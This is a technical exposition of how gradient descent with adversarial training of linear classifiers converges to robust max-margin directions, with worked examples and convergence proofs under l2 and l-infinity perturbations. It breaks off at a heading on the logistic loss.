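The only change from the ordinary support vector machine is the term $c\|w\|_p$, so the clean score that an example needs rises with the size of the weights. Dividing a unit vector with worst-case scores of at least $\gamma$ by $\gamma$ gives a vector of length $1/\gamma$ that meets the constraints, and multiplying by $\gamma$ reverses this. The shortest vector that meets the constraints therefore points along $u_{2,q}(c)$ and has length $1/\gamma_{2,q}(c)$. It is unique because the constraints are convex and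 the objective is strictly convex. Gradient descent therefore has a single limit direction even for $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, where several directions can share the largest $\ell_\infty$ margin.

The other problem keeps the ordinary constraints and changes the norm:

$$\min_w\ \|w\|_2 + \mu\|w\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \cdot z_i \ge 1 \ \text{ for all } i.$$

Li and colleagues obtain this form from the first-order conditions of the robust support vector machine, without working out the multiplier $\mu$. It has a simple value, $\mu = c / \gamma_{2,q}(c)$. To see this, write $\gamma$ for $\gamma_{2,q}(c)$. By the definition of the robust margin, every weight vector satisfies

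$$\min_i\ w \cdot z_i\ \le\ \gamma\|w\|_2 + c\|w\|_p.$$

If $w$ gives every clean example a score of at least 1, the right-hand side is at least 1. It equals 1 only when $w$ is the multiple of $u_{2,q}(c)$ whose smallest clean score is exactly 1. That multiple therefore minimises $\gamma\|w\|_2 + c\|w\|_p$, and dividing this expression by $\gamma$ gives the mixed norm.

The multiplier depends on the data through the robust margin. At $c = 0$ the multiplier is zero, which recovers the ordinary support vector machine. As $c$ approaches $\gamma_q$, the robust margin falls to zero and the multiplier goes to infinity, so the $\ell_p$ norm dominates. Minimising the $\ell_p$ norm alone under these constraints would maximise the $\ell_q$ margin.

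The mixed norm corresponds to a distance whose unit ball is the Euclidean ball thickened by an $\ell_q$ ball of radius $\mu$. For $\ell_\infty$ perturbations in the plane, this is a square with rounded corners, nearly a circle when $c$ is small and nearly a square as $c$ approaches $\gamma_\infty$. Gradient descent selects the boundary that leaves room for the largest such shape around every training point.

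When the perturbation radius is above $\gamma_q$, the equivalent $\ell_p$ penalty comes from the loss and does not depend on the training algorithm. Below $\gamma_q$, the perturbations contribute the $\ell_p$ part of the mixed norm, and gradient descent contributes the Euclidean part.

### $\ell_2$ perturbations leave the direction unchanged

With $q = 2$, the term $c\|w\|_p$ is simply $c$ for every unit vector, and

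$$\gamma_{2,2}(c) = \max_{\|w\|_2 = 1}\ \min_i\ w \cdot z_i - c = \gamma_2 - c.$$

Subtracting the same constant from every candidate direction's margin does not change which direction is best, so the robust max-margin direction is the ordinary $\ell_2$ maximum-margin direction at every radius below $\gamma_2$. The other formulations give the same direction. The mixed norm is a multiple of the Euclidean norm, and as $c$ increases, the solution of the robust support vector machine grows to length $1/(\gamma_2 - c)$ but keeps its direction. In the plane, the perturbations turn each training point into a disc of radius $c$, which brings it closer by $c$ to every boundary that classifies it correctly.

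Li and colleagues point out that clean training already converges to the linear classifier most robust to $\ell_2$ perturbations of the training points. Adversarial training cannot improve on that classifier, so with $\ell_2$ perturbations the two methods can differ only in how they converge to it.

### How other perturbations move the direction

For other norms, the term $c\|w\|_p$ varies among vectors of the same Euclidean length, so the perturbations penalise some directions of $w$ more than others. Among unit vectors in the plane, the $\ell_1$ norm is 1 along an axis and 1.41 along the diagonal, so an $\ell_\infty$ adversary can lower the score 41% more when $w$ points along the diagonal than when it points along an axis.

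To see how, let $m_2(w)$ and $m_q(w)$ be the $\ell_2$ and $\ell_q$ margins of a unit vector $w$ that separates the data. Its smallest clean score is $m_2(w)$, and it is also $m_q(w)\|w\|_p$. Substituting for $\|w\|_p$, the smallest worst-case score is

$$m_2(w) \left(1 - \frac{c}{m_q(w)}\right).$$

Gradient descent converges to the direction that maximizes this product. When the radius $c$ is zero, only the $\ell_2$ margin matters. When $c$ is positive, the score of each direction $w$ falls by the fraction $c/m_q(w)$, which is smaller for directions with a larger $\ell_q$ margin.

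Increasing the radius can never reduce the $\ell_q$ margin of the selected classifier. Suppose that, of two directions, the one with the larger $\ell_q$ margin has the higher worst-case score at some radius. At a larger radius, both scores fall, but the direction with the smaller $\ell_q$ margin loses a larger fraction of its score, so its score stays lower. The $\ell_2$ margin of the selected classifier can never increase with the radius, because a direction with larger values of both margins would already have been selected at the smaller radius.

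The $\ell_q$ margin of the selected direction lies between $c$ and $\gamma_q$, so it approaches $\gamma_q$ as $c$ does. If several directions share the largest $\ell_q$ margin, the selected direction converges to the one with the largest $\ell_2$ margin. For instance, if the signed examples are $(1, 1)$ and $(2, 2)$, every direction with non-negative weights has an $\ell_\infty$ margin of 1, and gradient descent selects $(1, 1)$ at every radius below 1.

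Adversarial training does not always change the direction that gradient descent selects. In some data sets one direction maximises both margins, and gradient descent selects it at every radius below $\gamma_q$. Li and colleagues' claim, made when introducing their proofs for $\ell_q$ perturbations, that adversarial training changes the implicit bias however small the perturbation is, is therefore too strong. Their numerical experiment uses such a data set. Its signed examples are $(-0.5, 1)$, $(0.5, 1)$, $(0.75, 1)$ and $(2, 1)$, and the direction $(0, 1)$ has the largest $\ell_2$ margin and the largest $\ell_\infty$ margin, both equal to 1. They trained with $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of size 0.5 and with $\ell_q$ perturbations for $q = 1000$, and the two runs behaved similarly over 500,000 steps. The experiment cannot show that perturbations change the direction, because clean training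 has the same limit on these data.

### A single example under $\ell_\infty$ perturbations

With one signed example $z$, the $\ell_\infty$ solution has a closed form, which Feng and Paudice derive. For any unit vector $w$,

$$w \cdot z - c\|w\|_1\ \le\ \sum_j (|z_j| - c)\,|w_j|\ \le\ \sum_j (|z_j| - c)_+\,|w_j|\ \le\ \big\|(|z| - c)_+\big\|_2,$$

where $(a)_+$ is $a$ if $a$ is positive and zero otherwise. The first inequality becomes an equality when each weight has the sign of its feature. For the next one, the weight must be zero wherever $|z_j|$ is below $c$. The last is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which is tight when the absolute weights are proportional to $(|z_j| - c)_+$. One vector meets all of these conditions,

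$$u_{2,\infty}(c)\ \propto\ \mathrm{sign}(z_j)\,(|z_j| - c)_+ \quad \text{in each coordinate } j,$$

and the robust margin is the length of the vector on the right.

The solution is the example with each coordinate shrunk towards zero by $c$, stopping at zero. Features smaller than the radius get no weight, because the adversary can reverse their sign and any weight on them would lower the worst-case score. Larger features get weight in proportion to what is left after the worst perturbation. The shrunk point is the point closest to the origin in the box around $z$.

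For the data set with examples at $(2, 1)$ and $(-2, -1)$, whose signed examples are both $(2, 1)$, the selected direction is $(2 - c,\, 1 - c)$ for radii $c$ up to 1 and $(1, 0)$ from there to the threshold at 2. With $c = 0.5$ it is $(1.5, 0.5)$, the same direction as $(3, 1)$, which lies between the directions with the largest $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ margins. It is already $(1, 0)$ at $c = 1$, half the threshold.

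Li and colleagues use a similar data set to show that training against $\ell_q$ perturbations does not always maximise the $\ell_q$ margin. Their signed examples are both $(10, 1)$, and clean gradient descent from zero points along $(10, 1)$ after a single step. With $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of size 0.5, the limit direction is $(9.5, 0.5)$, or equivalently $(19, 1)$, but $(1, 0)$ has the largest $\ell_\infty$ margin.

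The effect can be much larger in high dimensions. Feng and Paudice study a single example with one feature equal to 2 and many tiny ones. Suppose there are 10,000 tiny features, each equal to 0.01. Clean training selects weights proportional to the features. When scaled to equal the features, these weights give a clean score of 5 and have an $\ell_1$ norm of 102, so the $\ell_\infty$ margin is only $5/102$, about 0.049. An adversary who shifts every feature by 0.05 defeats this classifier. Adversarial training at any radius from 0.01 up to the threshold gives the tiny features no weight and selects a classifier with an $\ell_\infty$ margin of 2.

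### Two examples under $\ell_\infty$ perturbations

A data set from Feng and Paudice, with examples at $(1/2, 1/4)$ and $(1/2, 1/2)$, both labeled $+1$, shows the whole path of the direction. The largest $\ell_\infty$ margin is $\gamma_\infty = 1/2$. If $|w_1| + |w_2| = 1$, the score of $(1/2, 1/4)$ is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}|w_1| + \tfrac{1}{4}|w_2| \le \tfrac{1}{2}$, and $w = (1, 0)$ gives both examples a score of exactly $1/2$.

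The example at $(1/2, 1/4)$ alone determines the solution. Shrinking it gives

$$u_{2,\infty}(c)\ \propto\ \big(\tfrac{1}{2} - c,\ (\tfrac{1}{4} - c)_+\big).$$

Both weights are non-negative, so the example at $(1/2, 1/2)$ scores at least as high and its constraint changes nothing.

| Radius $c$ | Selected direction | Robust margin | $\ell_2$ margin | $\ell_\infty$ margin | Multiplier $\mu$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
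| 0 | $(2, 1)$ | 0.559 | 0.559 | 0.417 | 0 |
| 1/8 | $(3, 1)$ | 0.395 | 0.553 | 0.4375 | 0.316 |
| 3/16 | $(5, 1)$ | 0.319 | 0.539 | 0.458 | 0.588 |
| 1/4 | $(1, 0)$ | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3/8 | $(1, 0)$ | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 |

As the radius grows from zero to $1/4$, the $\ell_\infty$ margin rises by a fifth and the $\ell_2$ margin falls by about a tenth. From $1/4$ on, the direction stays at $(1, 0)$ and only the robust margin keeps falling, reaching zero at the threshold $c = 1/2$.

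The robust support vector machine gives the same answers. At $c = 1/8$ its solution is $(2.4, 0.8)$, which has an $\ell_1$ norm of 3.2, so each example needs a clean score of at least $1 + 3.2/8 = 1.4$. The example at $(1/2, 1/4)$ has a score of exactly 1.4, and the other has a score of 1.6.

The direction turns because the worst perturbation subtracts $c$ from both coordinates of every example while both weights are positive. At $c = 1/8$, gradient descent in effect trains on clean examples at $(3/8, 1/8)$ and $(3/8, 3/8)$, whose $\ell_2$ maximum-margin direction is $(3, 1)$. At a radius above $1/4$, the shift makes the second coordinate of the example at $(1/2, 1/4)$ negative. A large second weight would then lower that example's score and increase its influence on the next step, which would push the weight back down. The second weight stays bounded while the first keeps growing, so the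 direction tends to $(1, 0)$.

An attack that lowers both coordinates by 0.45 moves the example at $(0.5, 0.25)$ to $(0.05, -0.20)$. The classifier $(2, 1)$ from clean training misclassifies the moved point, with a score of $0.10 - 0.20 = -0.10$. The classifier $(3, 1)$, trained at $c = 1/8$, also misclassifies it, with a score of $-0.05$. The classifier $(1, 0)$ still classifies it correctly, with a score of $0.05$. No perturbation of size 0.45 can make $(1, 0)$ misclassify either training point, because its $\ell_\infty$ margin is 0.5, even when the training radius was only $1/4$.

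### What the limit guarantees

The smallest clean score of $u_{2,q}(c)$ is its robust margin plus $c\|u_{2,q}(c)\|_p$. Dividing by the $\ell_p$ norm gives its $\ell_q$ margin,

$$c + \frac{\gamma_{2,q}(c)}{\|u_{2,q}(c)\|_p}.$$

Li and colleagues state the guarantee as an $\ell_q$ margin of at least $c$. Below the threshold, the formula gives a margin that is always somewhat larger than $c$. In the two-example data set with $c = 1/8$, the margin is $0.125 + 0.3125 = 0.4375$. In the limit, no perturbation within the training radius can change the prediction on any training point.

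That part of the guarantee does not depend on the implicit bias, since it holds for every direction along which the worst-case loss goes to zero. In the two-example data set, even the clean classifier is robust to perturbations of size $1/8$. Gradient descent adds a Euclidean safety distance. After the adversary has used the full $\ell_q$ budget $c$, any further change of Euclidean length less than $\gamma_{2,q}(c)$ still leaves every training point correctly classified, and no other linear classifier through the origin makes this distance larger.

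The theorem does not guarantee the largest $\ell_q$ margin, and the selected margin can be much smaller. In the example with 10,000 tiny features, training at $c = 0.005$ halves the tiny features and leaves the large one almost unchanged. The selected classifier has an $\ell_\infty$ margin of about 0.086. This exceeds both the training radius and the 0.049 margin from clean training, but a classifier that uses only the large feature has a margin of 2. Doubling the radius to 0.01 removes the tiny features and gives that margin of 2.

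The radius needed to reach the best $\ell_\infty$ margin therefore depends on the data. For a single example with one largest feature, it is the size of the second-largest feature. That is half the threshold for $(2, 1)$, a tenth for $(10, 1)$ and a two-hundredth for the example with the tiny features.

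## Why gradient descent converges to the robust max-margin direction

The convergence proofs split the weights into a part along the limit direction $u$ and a part orthogonal to it,

$$w(t) = v(t)\,u + r(t), \qquad r(t) \perp u.$$

The direction of $w(t)$ converges to $u$ if $v(t)$ is positive and outgrows the length of $r(t)$. For $\ell_2$ perturbations, Li and colleagues show that, under a condition on the support vectors, $v$ grows without limit while $r$ stays bounded. For $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, $r$ can also grow without limit, but Feng and Paudice show that it grows far more slowly than $v$ for any constant step size.

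### Every step has a component along the limit direction

Take $\ell_2$ perturbations with $c < \gamma_2$, the exponential loss, examples of length at most 1, and the $\ell_2$ maximum-margin direction $u_2$. The worst perturbation shifts every signed example by $-c\,w/\|w\|_2$, so the step direction is

$$-\nabla L_c(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n e^{-s_i(w)}\Big(z_i - c\,\frac{w}{\|w\|_2}\Big), \qquad s_i(w) = w \cdot z_i - c\|w\|_2.$$

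Each $z_i$ has an inner product of at least $\gamma_2$ with $u_2$, and the shift can take away at most $c$. Averaging over the examples gives the first lemma of Li and colleagues,

$$-\nabla L_c(w) \cdot u_2\ \ge\ (\gamma_2 - c)\,L_c(w)\ >\ 0.$$

Every update therefore makes an acute angle with $u_2$. The clean version of this inequality ($c = 0$) is the first step of the short proof for steepest descent.

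Even if every step makes an acute angle with $u_2$, the weights may not converge to that direction. Suppose the signed examples are two copies of $(0.8, 0.6)$ and one of $(0.8, -0.6)$, so that $u_2 = (1, 0)$ and $\gamma_2 = 0.8$, and let $c = 0.4$. No shifted example is longer than $1 + c = 1.4$, so the cosine of the angle is at least $(\gamma_2 - c)/(1 + c) = 0.4/1.4$, and the angle is less than 74 degrees. With only this bound on each step, the weights could still end up pointing anywhere within about 73 degrees of $u_2$.

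The lemma does keep the weights away from the origin, where the worst-case loss has a kink and unbounded curvature. At $w(0) = 0$ no perturbation changes any score, so the algorithm takes its first step, of size $\eta_0$, on the clean examples. That step brings $v$ to at least $\eta_0\gamma_2$, and every later step increases $v$. Along the rest of the path, the second derivative of $L_c$ in any direction is at most

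$$\Big((1+c)^2 + \frac{2c}{\eta_0\gamma_2}\Big)\,L_c(w).$$

This bound shrinks with the loss, so a step size that is small enough after the first step stays small enough. Li and colleagues use $\eta_0 = 1$ and then a constant step size $\eta$ of at most

$$\frac{\gamma_2/e}{(1+c)^3\gamma_2 + 2c(1+c)},$$

or 1 if that is smaller. In the example the limit is about 0.089.

With such steps, each update lowers the loss by at least $\tfrac{\eta}{2}\|\nabla L_c\|_2^2$. By the lemma, $\|\nabla L_c\|_2 \ge (\gamma_2 - c)L_c$, so the decrease is at least $\tfrac{\eta}{2}(\gamma_2 - c)^2 L_c^2$. If the loss stayed above some positive level, it would fall by at least a fixed amount at every step and eventually become negative, which is impossible. The loss therefore tends to zero. Since the loss has a positive minimum on every bounded set of weights, the length of $w(t)$ must grow without limit.

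### The orthogonal part stays bounded

It remains to show that the growth happens along $u_2$. Li and colleagues assume that the support vectors span the whole space, and they measure how well these vectors surround $u_2$ by

$$\alpha = \min_{\|\xi\|_2 = 1,\ \xi \perp u_2}\ \max_{i \in S}\ \xi \cdot z_i,$$

where $S$ is the set of support vectors. If $\alpha$ is positive, then whichever way $r$ points, some support vector $z_j$ points at least partly the other way, with $z_j \cdot r \le -\alpha\|r\|_2$.

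Three effects then act on $r$:

- The support vector $z_j$ pulls $r$ back. Its score falls as $r$ lengthens, so its loss contains the factor $e^{\alpha\|r\|_2}$ and the pull increases exponentially.
- Examples with $z_i \cdot r > 0$ push $r$ outwards, but their loss falls as $r$ lengthens. With $x = z_i \cdot r$, the push is proportional to at most $xe^{-x}$, which never exceeds $1/e$.
- The perturbation shortens $r$, because the orthogonal part of the shift is $-c\,r/\|w\|_2$.

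Leaving out the help from the perturbation, these effects add up to

$$\nabla L_c(w) \cdot r\ \ge\ e^{c\|w\|_2 - \gamma_2 v}\Big(\frac{1}{n}\,\alpha\|r\|_2\,e^{\alpha\|r\|_2} - \frac{1}{e}\Big).$$

The right-hand side is positive once $\|r\|_2$ reaches $(1 + \log n)/\alpha$. Beyond that length, a step can lengthen $r$ only by overshooting, and it then increases $\|r\|_2^2$ by at most $\eta^2\|\nabla L_c\|_2^2$, which is no more than twice the amount by which the step lowers the loss. The total decrease in the loss is finite, so $r$ stays bounded. Li and colleagues bound $\|r\|_2$ by $(1 + \log n)/\alpha + 20$. As $\|w\|_2$ goes to infinity, $r$ becomes negligible relative to $w$, and the direction of $w$ converges to $u_2$.

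In the three-example data set, $\alpha$ is 0.6. The two copies of $(0.8, 0.6)$ push the second weight, $r$, up and the single example pushes it down. On clean data they balance when $2e^{-0.6r} = e^{0.6r}$, which gives $r = \log 2/1.2 \approx 0.58$. The $\ell_2$ perturbations also pull the second weight towards zero, but this pull fades as the first weight keeps growing, so the second weight converges to the same value.

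Li and colleagues cite a proof by Ji and Telgarsky (2019) that $\alpha$ is positive with probability one for data from a continuous distribution. Support vectors that span the space do not by themselves guarantee a positive $\alpha$. For example, if the signed examples are $(0.5, 0)$ and $(0.5, 0.5)$, then $u_2 = (1, 0)$, and both examples are support vectors that together span the plane. But neither example ever pushes the second weight down, so $\alpha = 0$, and the second weight grows without limit, although more slowly than the first. $\alpha$ is positive if the support vectors span the space and all have positive coefficients in the sum that gives the support vector machine solution.

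Support vectors also cannot span the whole space when there are more features than examples. With $\ell_2$ perturbations, the weights start at zero and stay in the span of the examples, so the support vectors only need to span that smaller space. They cannot do so if the examples are linearly independent and some of them are not support vectors. The direction still converges in these cases, but the proof has to use the margin instead of a bound on $r$.

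### What the limit must be if it exists

The acute-angle lemma carries over to $\ell_q$ perturbations. By definition, $u_{2,q}(c)$ gives every allowed perturbation of every example a score of at least $\gamma_{2,q}(c)$, and the perturbations used in training are among them. Hence

$$-\nabla L_c(w) \cdot u_{2,q}(c)\ \ge\ \gamma_{2,q}(c)\,L_c(w).$$

The bound on $r$ is harder to extend because the shift is now $-c\,g$, where $g$ is a subgradient of $\|w\|_p$. This shift can lengthen $r$ as well as shorten it.

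Li and colleagues first explain the limit with a heuristic argument, which carries the KKT argument for clean training over to the shifted examples $z_i - c\,g$. Suppose that the direction of $w(t)$ converges. The subgradient $g$ depends only on the direction of the weights, so it should approach a fixed vector $g_\infty$. The limit is then a sum of shifted examples with non-negative coefficients, and only those with the smallest worst-case score count. If we rescale the limit so that this smallest score is 1 and call the result $\hat{w}$, it satisfies

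$$\hat{w} = \sum_i a_i\,(z_i - c\,g_\infty), \qquad a_i \ge 0, \qquad \hat{w} \cdot z_i \ge 1 + c\|\hat{w}\|_p,$$

with $a_i = 0$ whenever the last inequality is strict. These are the KKT conditions of the robust support vector machine, so $\hat{w}$ is its unique solution and points along $u_{2,q}(c)$.

The data set with examples at $(1/2, 1/4)$ and $(1/2, 1/2)$ illustrates the conditions. With $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of size $c = 1/8$, the solution is $(2.4, 0.8)$. Both weights are positive, so $g_\infty = (1, 1)$. The first shifted example is $(3/8, 1/8)$, and the solution is 6.4 times this vector. The second example has a worst-case score of 1.2, which exceeds 1, so its coefficient is zero.

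(Li and colleagues first scale the limit so that the smallest clean score is 1, and then multiply it by $1 + c\|w\|_p$ to obtain the conditions. The factor should be $1/(1 - c\|w\|_p)$. In this example the correct factor is 1.4, while theirs is about 1.29 and leaves the first example's worst-case score below 1.)

This argument identifies the only possible limit but does not prove that the direction converges. A direction can turn more and more slowly without converging, for instance if its angle increases like $\log\log t$.

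A second gap in the argument is that the subgradient $g$ need not converge even when the direction does. Suppose both signed examples are $(2, 1)$, with $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of size 1.5. The limit direction is $(1, 0)$, where the $\ell_1$ norm has a kink. When the second weight is positive, its step is proportional to $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$, and when it is negative, to $1 + 1.5 = 2.5$. The weight therefore keeps crossing zero and is positive in about five steps out of six. The KKT conditions require the second coordinate of $g_\infty$ to be $2/3$, since $1 - 1.5 \times 2/3 = 0$. The sign of the weight matches this value only when averaged over many steps.

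### A proof that does not assume a limit

For $1 < q < \infty$, Li and colleagues prove convergence by applying the margin argument for steepest descent to the worst-case loss. Write $\gamma$ for $\gamma_{2,q}(c)$, and let $P(t)$ be the total length of all the steps up to time $t$. The acute-angle lemma implies that $\|\nabla L_c\|_2 \ge \gamma L_c$. If the steps are small enough, each one lowers $\log L_c$ by at least $\gamma$ times its length, up to second-order errors with a finite total. As in the clean case, a bound on the loss gives a bound on the smallest score,

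$$\min_i\, s_i(w(t))\ \ge\ \gamma\,P(t) - \text{constant}.$$

Since $\|w(t)\|_2$ is at most $P(t)$ and goes to infinity, the smallest worst-case score divided by $\|w(t)\|_2$ is at least $\gamma$ in the limit. Only the direction $u_{2,q}(c)$ attains that value, so $w(t)/\|w(t)\|_2$ must converge to $u_{2,q}(c)$. This proof does not require a spanning condition on the support vectors, and it also covers $\ell_2$ perturbations.

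The proof's weakness is that it requires a very small step size. The second-order errors have a finite sum only because the loss falls at every step, and Li and colleagues ensure this by dividing the permitted step size by a factor that includes $e^{c\sqrt{d}}$, where $d$ is the number of features. With $c = 0.1$ and 10,000 features, this exponential is about 22,000, and the other factors reduce the permitted step size further, to less than one millionth.

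The exponential comes from the size of the first step. After a first step of size 1, the $\ell_p$ norm of the weights can be as large as $\sqrt{d}$, so the bound on the loss is about $e^{1 + c\sqrt{d}}$, and the bound on the curvature is proportional to the loss bound. A first step of size $1/(1 + c\sqrt{d})$ would keep the loss below $e$, and the step-size limit would then shrink only polynomially in $d$ for any fixed $q$. Even then, this kind of argument would not permit any constant step size for $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, because the $\ell_1$ norm has kinks.

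### Any constant step size under $\ell_\infty$ perturbations

Feng and Paudice avoid the curvature altogether. They use the logistic loss, summed over the examples, with $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of any size $c < \gamma_\infty$. When a weight is exactly zero, they set the corresponding coordinate of $g$ to zero, as the software library PyTorch does. Write $u$ for $u_{2,\infty}(c)$ and $\gamma$ for $\gamma_{2,\infty}(c)$. Their Theorem 3.1 states that for every constant step size $\eta > 0$, starting from zero,

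$$v(t)\ \ge\ \frac{1}{\gamma}\log\Big(1 + \frac{\eta\gamma^2}{2}\,t\Big), \qquad \|r(t)\|_2\ \le\ C\log\log t,$$

where $C$ does not depend on $t$ and the second bound holds from the third step on. The distance between $w(t)/\|w(t)\|_2$ and $u$ is at most $2\|r(t)\|_2/v(t)$, so the direction converges. Feng and Paudice say that the result extends to any fixed starting point and to other $\ell_q$ perturbations.

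**Growth along $u$.** The logistic loss weights example $i$ in each step by $\lambda_i = 1/(1 + e^{s_i})$. By the acute-angle argument, each step increases $v$ by at least $\eta\gamma\sum_i\lambda_i$. This bound also holds at kinks, because the coordinates of $g$ always lie between $-1$ and $1$, so the shift can lower the inner product with $u$ by at most $c\|u\|_1$.

To show that $v$ keeps growing, the proof needs an example whose score is not too large. The KKT conditions supply it. Here they describe the solution $\hat{w}$ of the robust support vector machine, which certainly exists, and not a limit that might not. Since $\hat{w}$ is orthogonal to $r$,

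$$\sum_i a_i\,(z_i - c\,g_\infty) \cdot r = 0.$$

The terms cannot all be positive, so some example $j$ with $a_j > 0$ has $(z_j - c\,g_\infty) \cdot r \le 0$. Its worst-case score at $w$ is then at most $\gamma v$, and $\lambda_j$ is at least $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{-\gamma v}$. Each step therefore satisfies

$$v(t+1) - v(t)\ \ge\ \frac{\eta\gamma}{2}\,e^{-\gamma v(t)}.$$

It follows that $e^{\gamma v}$ increases by at least $\eta\gamma^2/2$ per step, which gives the logarithmic bound.

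**Comparison with a reference path.** Since the worst-case loss is convex, every gradient step satisfies, for any weight vector $a$,

$$\|w(t+1) - a\|_2^2\ \le\ \|w(t) - a\|_2^2 + 2\eta\big(L_c(a) - L_c(w(t))\big) + \|w(t+1) - w(t)\|_2^2.$$

If $a$ has a lower loss than $w(t)$, the middle term brings the weights closer to $a$, while the last term accounts for overshooting. Proofs for small steps bound the last term using the decrease in the loss. With large steps the loss can rise, so Feng and Paudice use the growth of $v$ instead. Each step has length at most $\eta M\sum_i\lambda_i$, where $M = \max_i\|x_i\|_2 + c\sqrt{d}$, and increases $v$ by at least $\eta\gamma\sum_i\lambda_i$. Since $\sum_i\lambda_i \le n$, the squared step lengths up to time $t$ sum to at most $Kv(t)$, with $K = \eta nM^2/\gamma$.

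For $a$ they choose a point that moves along $u$,

$$a(t) = \frac{1}{\gamma}\log\Big(1 + \frac{\eta\gamma^2}{2}\,t\Big)\,u.$$

The lower bound on $v$ means that the weights are always at least as far along $u$ as this point, so moving the point forward never increases the distance to them. The loss at $a(t)$ falls like $1/t$, and its sum over time grows like $\log t$. If $D(t)$ is the distance between $w(t)$ and $a(t)$, adding up the inequality gives

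$$D(t)^2\ \le\ O(\log t) + K\,v(t), \qquad v(t)\ \le\ D(t) + O(\log t).$$

Substituting the second bound into the first shows that $D(t)$ grows no faster than $\sqrt{\log t}$. The orthogonal part $r$ has length at most $D(t)$, while $v$ grows at least as fast as $\log t$, so this bound is enough to prove that the direction converges to $u$.

### Why the orthogonal part may grow

To sharpen the bound on $r$, the reference path has to allow for sideways movement. When $v$ is large, the loss at $vu + r$ is approximately

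$$e^{-\gamma v}F(r), \qquad F(r) = \sum_{i \in S} e^{-p_i(r)},$$

where $S$ now contains the examples with the smallest worst-case score under $u$, and $p_i(r)$ is the change in example $i$'s worst-case score when $r$ is added to $vu$. A lower $F$ means a lower loss at the same $v$. But $F$ may have no minimiser, and then lowering it towards its infimum requires ever longer vectors $r$.

This happens for the examples at $(1/2, 1/4)$ and $(1/2, 1/2)$ when $c = 1/4$. The limit direction is $(1, 0)$, so $r$ is the second weight. While both weights are positive, the shifted examples are $(1/4, 0)$ and $(1/4, 1/4)$, half-size copies of the pair for which $\alpha$ was zero. A second weight of $r$ adds nothing to the first score and $r/4$ to the second, so $F(r) = 1 + e^{-r/4}$, which approaches 1 but never reaches it. Feng and Paudice prove that the first weight grows like $4\log t$ and the second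 like $4\log\log t$, up to bounded terms. So $r$ has no constant bound, even though the shifted support vectors span the plane.

In general, they show that a vector of length proportional to $1 + \log(1/\varepsilon)$ is enough to bring $F$ within $\varepsilon$ of its infimum. To bound $r$ at a given step $T$, they set $\varepsilon = 1/\log(T+2)$, which gives a vector $q_T$ whose length grows only like $\log\log T$. They then compare $w(t)$ with the reference point $v(t)u + q_T$. The main part of the reference point's excess loss at step $t$ is at most a constant times $1/(t\log T)$. Over $T$ steps this adds up to at most a constant, because the sum of $1/t$ is about $\log T$. The remaining errors, which come from approximating the logistic loss by an exponential and from examples outside $S$, also have bounded sums.

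The comparison starts at about step $e^{(\log\log T)^2}$, which is roughly the thousandth step when $T$ is a million. By then, the earlier bound of order $\sqrt{\log t}$ limits $r$ to order $\log\log T$. The formula for $p_i$ requires that adding $q_T$ to $v$ not change the sign of any weight that is non-zero in $u$, and $v$ is large enough by this step to ensure that when $T$ is large. The total squared length of the steps is finite because the earlier bound makes $\sum_i\lambda_i$ fall at least as fast as $t^{-3/4}$. The distance between $r$ and $q_T$ can therefore increase only by a bounded amount between the start of the comparison and step $T$, so $r(T)$ is of order $\log\log T$.

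### What the new proof removes

The theorem no longer requires a smoothed $\ell_1$ norm or steps that are exponentially small in $\sqrt{d}$, and the loss does not have to fall at every step. The proof is modeled on that of Wu, Braverman and Lee (2023), who analyzed clean training with large steps and imposed rank conditions on the data to keep $r$ bounded. Feng and Paudice avoid these conditions by allowing $r$ to grow.

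The constants still depend on the dimension, because $M$ contains $c\sqrt{d}$ and the constant $C$ from their proof grows exponentially with $M^2$. In high dimensions, the guarantee may therefore become informative only after an enormous number of steps. Even the simpler $\sqrt{\log t}$ bound has large constants. For the two-example data set with $c = 1/4$ and $\eta = 1$, it limits $\|r(t)\|_2$ to about $21\sqrt{\log t}$. The resulting bound on the directional error takes about $10^{15}$ steps to fall below 2, the largest possible distance between two unit vectors.

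## How soon the loss falls and the training points become robust

The training points are robust at radius $c$ as soon as every worst-case score is positive, which can happen long before the direction of the weights settles. With $\ell_2$ perturbations, the number of steps needed to make the points robust has a polynomial bound that does not depend on the number of features. With $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, the number of features matters, and no constant step size lowers the loss at a uniform rate across all data sets.

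### The adversarial perceptron

The perceptron is a classical algorithm that looks at one example at a time and changes the weights only when it gets that example wrong. Charles and colleagues study an adversarial version with $\ell_2$ perturbations. It starts from zero, and whenever an example's worst-case score $w \cdot z_i - c\|w\|_2$ is zero or negative, it makes the update

$$w\ \leftarrow\ w + z_i - c\,\frac{w}{\|w\|_2},$$

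without the last term if $w$ is still zero. If the examples have length at most 1 and $c < \gamma_2$, the algorithm makes at most

$$\left(\frac{1 + c}{\gamma_2 - c}\right)^2$$

updates. After the last one, every training point has an $\ell_2$ margin of at least $c$.

The proof compares how fast $w \cdot u_2$ and $\|w\|_2$ grow. Each update raises $w \cdot u_2$ by at least $\gamma_2 - c$, so after $T$ updates it is at least $T(\gamma_2 - c)$. Each update also changes $\|w\|_2^2$ by twice the worst-case score, which is not positive, plus the squared length of the shifted example, which is at most $(1 + c)^2$. So after $T$ updates $\|w\|_2$ is at most $\sqrt{T}(1 + c)$. Since $u_2$ is a unit vector, $w \cdot u_2$ cannot exceed $\|w\|_2$. Hence $T(\gamma_2 - c) \le \sqrt{T}(1 + c)$, and solving for $T$ gives the bound.

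At $c = 0$ this is the classical bound of $1/\gamma_2^2$ updates for finding any separator. When $\gamma_2$ is small, a margin of $\gamma_2/2$ costs only about four times as much. The bound grows quickly near the threshold: for $\gamma_2 = 1$ it is 9 updates at $c = 0.5$ and 361 at $c = 0.9$. (The true count in that case is one, because signed examples of length at most 1 with a margin of 1 must all coincide.)

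The earlier data set, with two copies of $(0.8, 0.6)$ and one of $(0.8, -0.6)$, has $\gamma_2 = 0.8$. On this data, the clean perceptron moves to $(0.8, 0.6)$ and stops, because that vector classifies every point correctly, though with a margin of only 0.28. The adversarial perceptron with $c = 0.4$ makes one more update, to $(1.28, -0.24)$, and stops with a margin of 0.68. The upper bound is 12 updates.

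### Logistic loss

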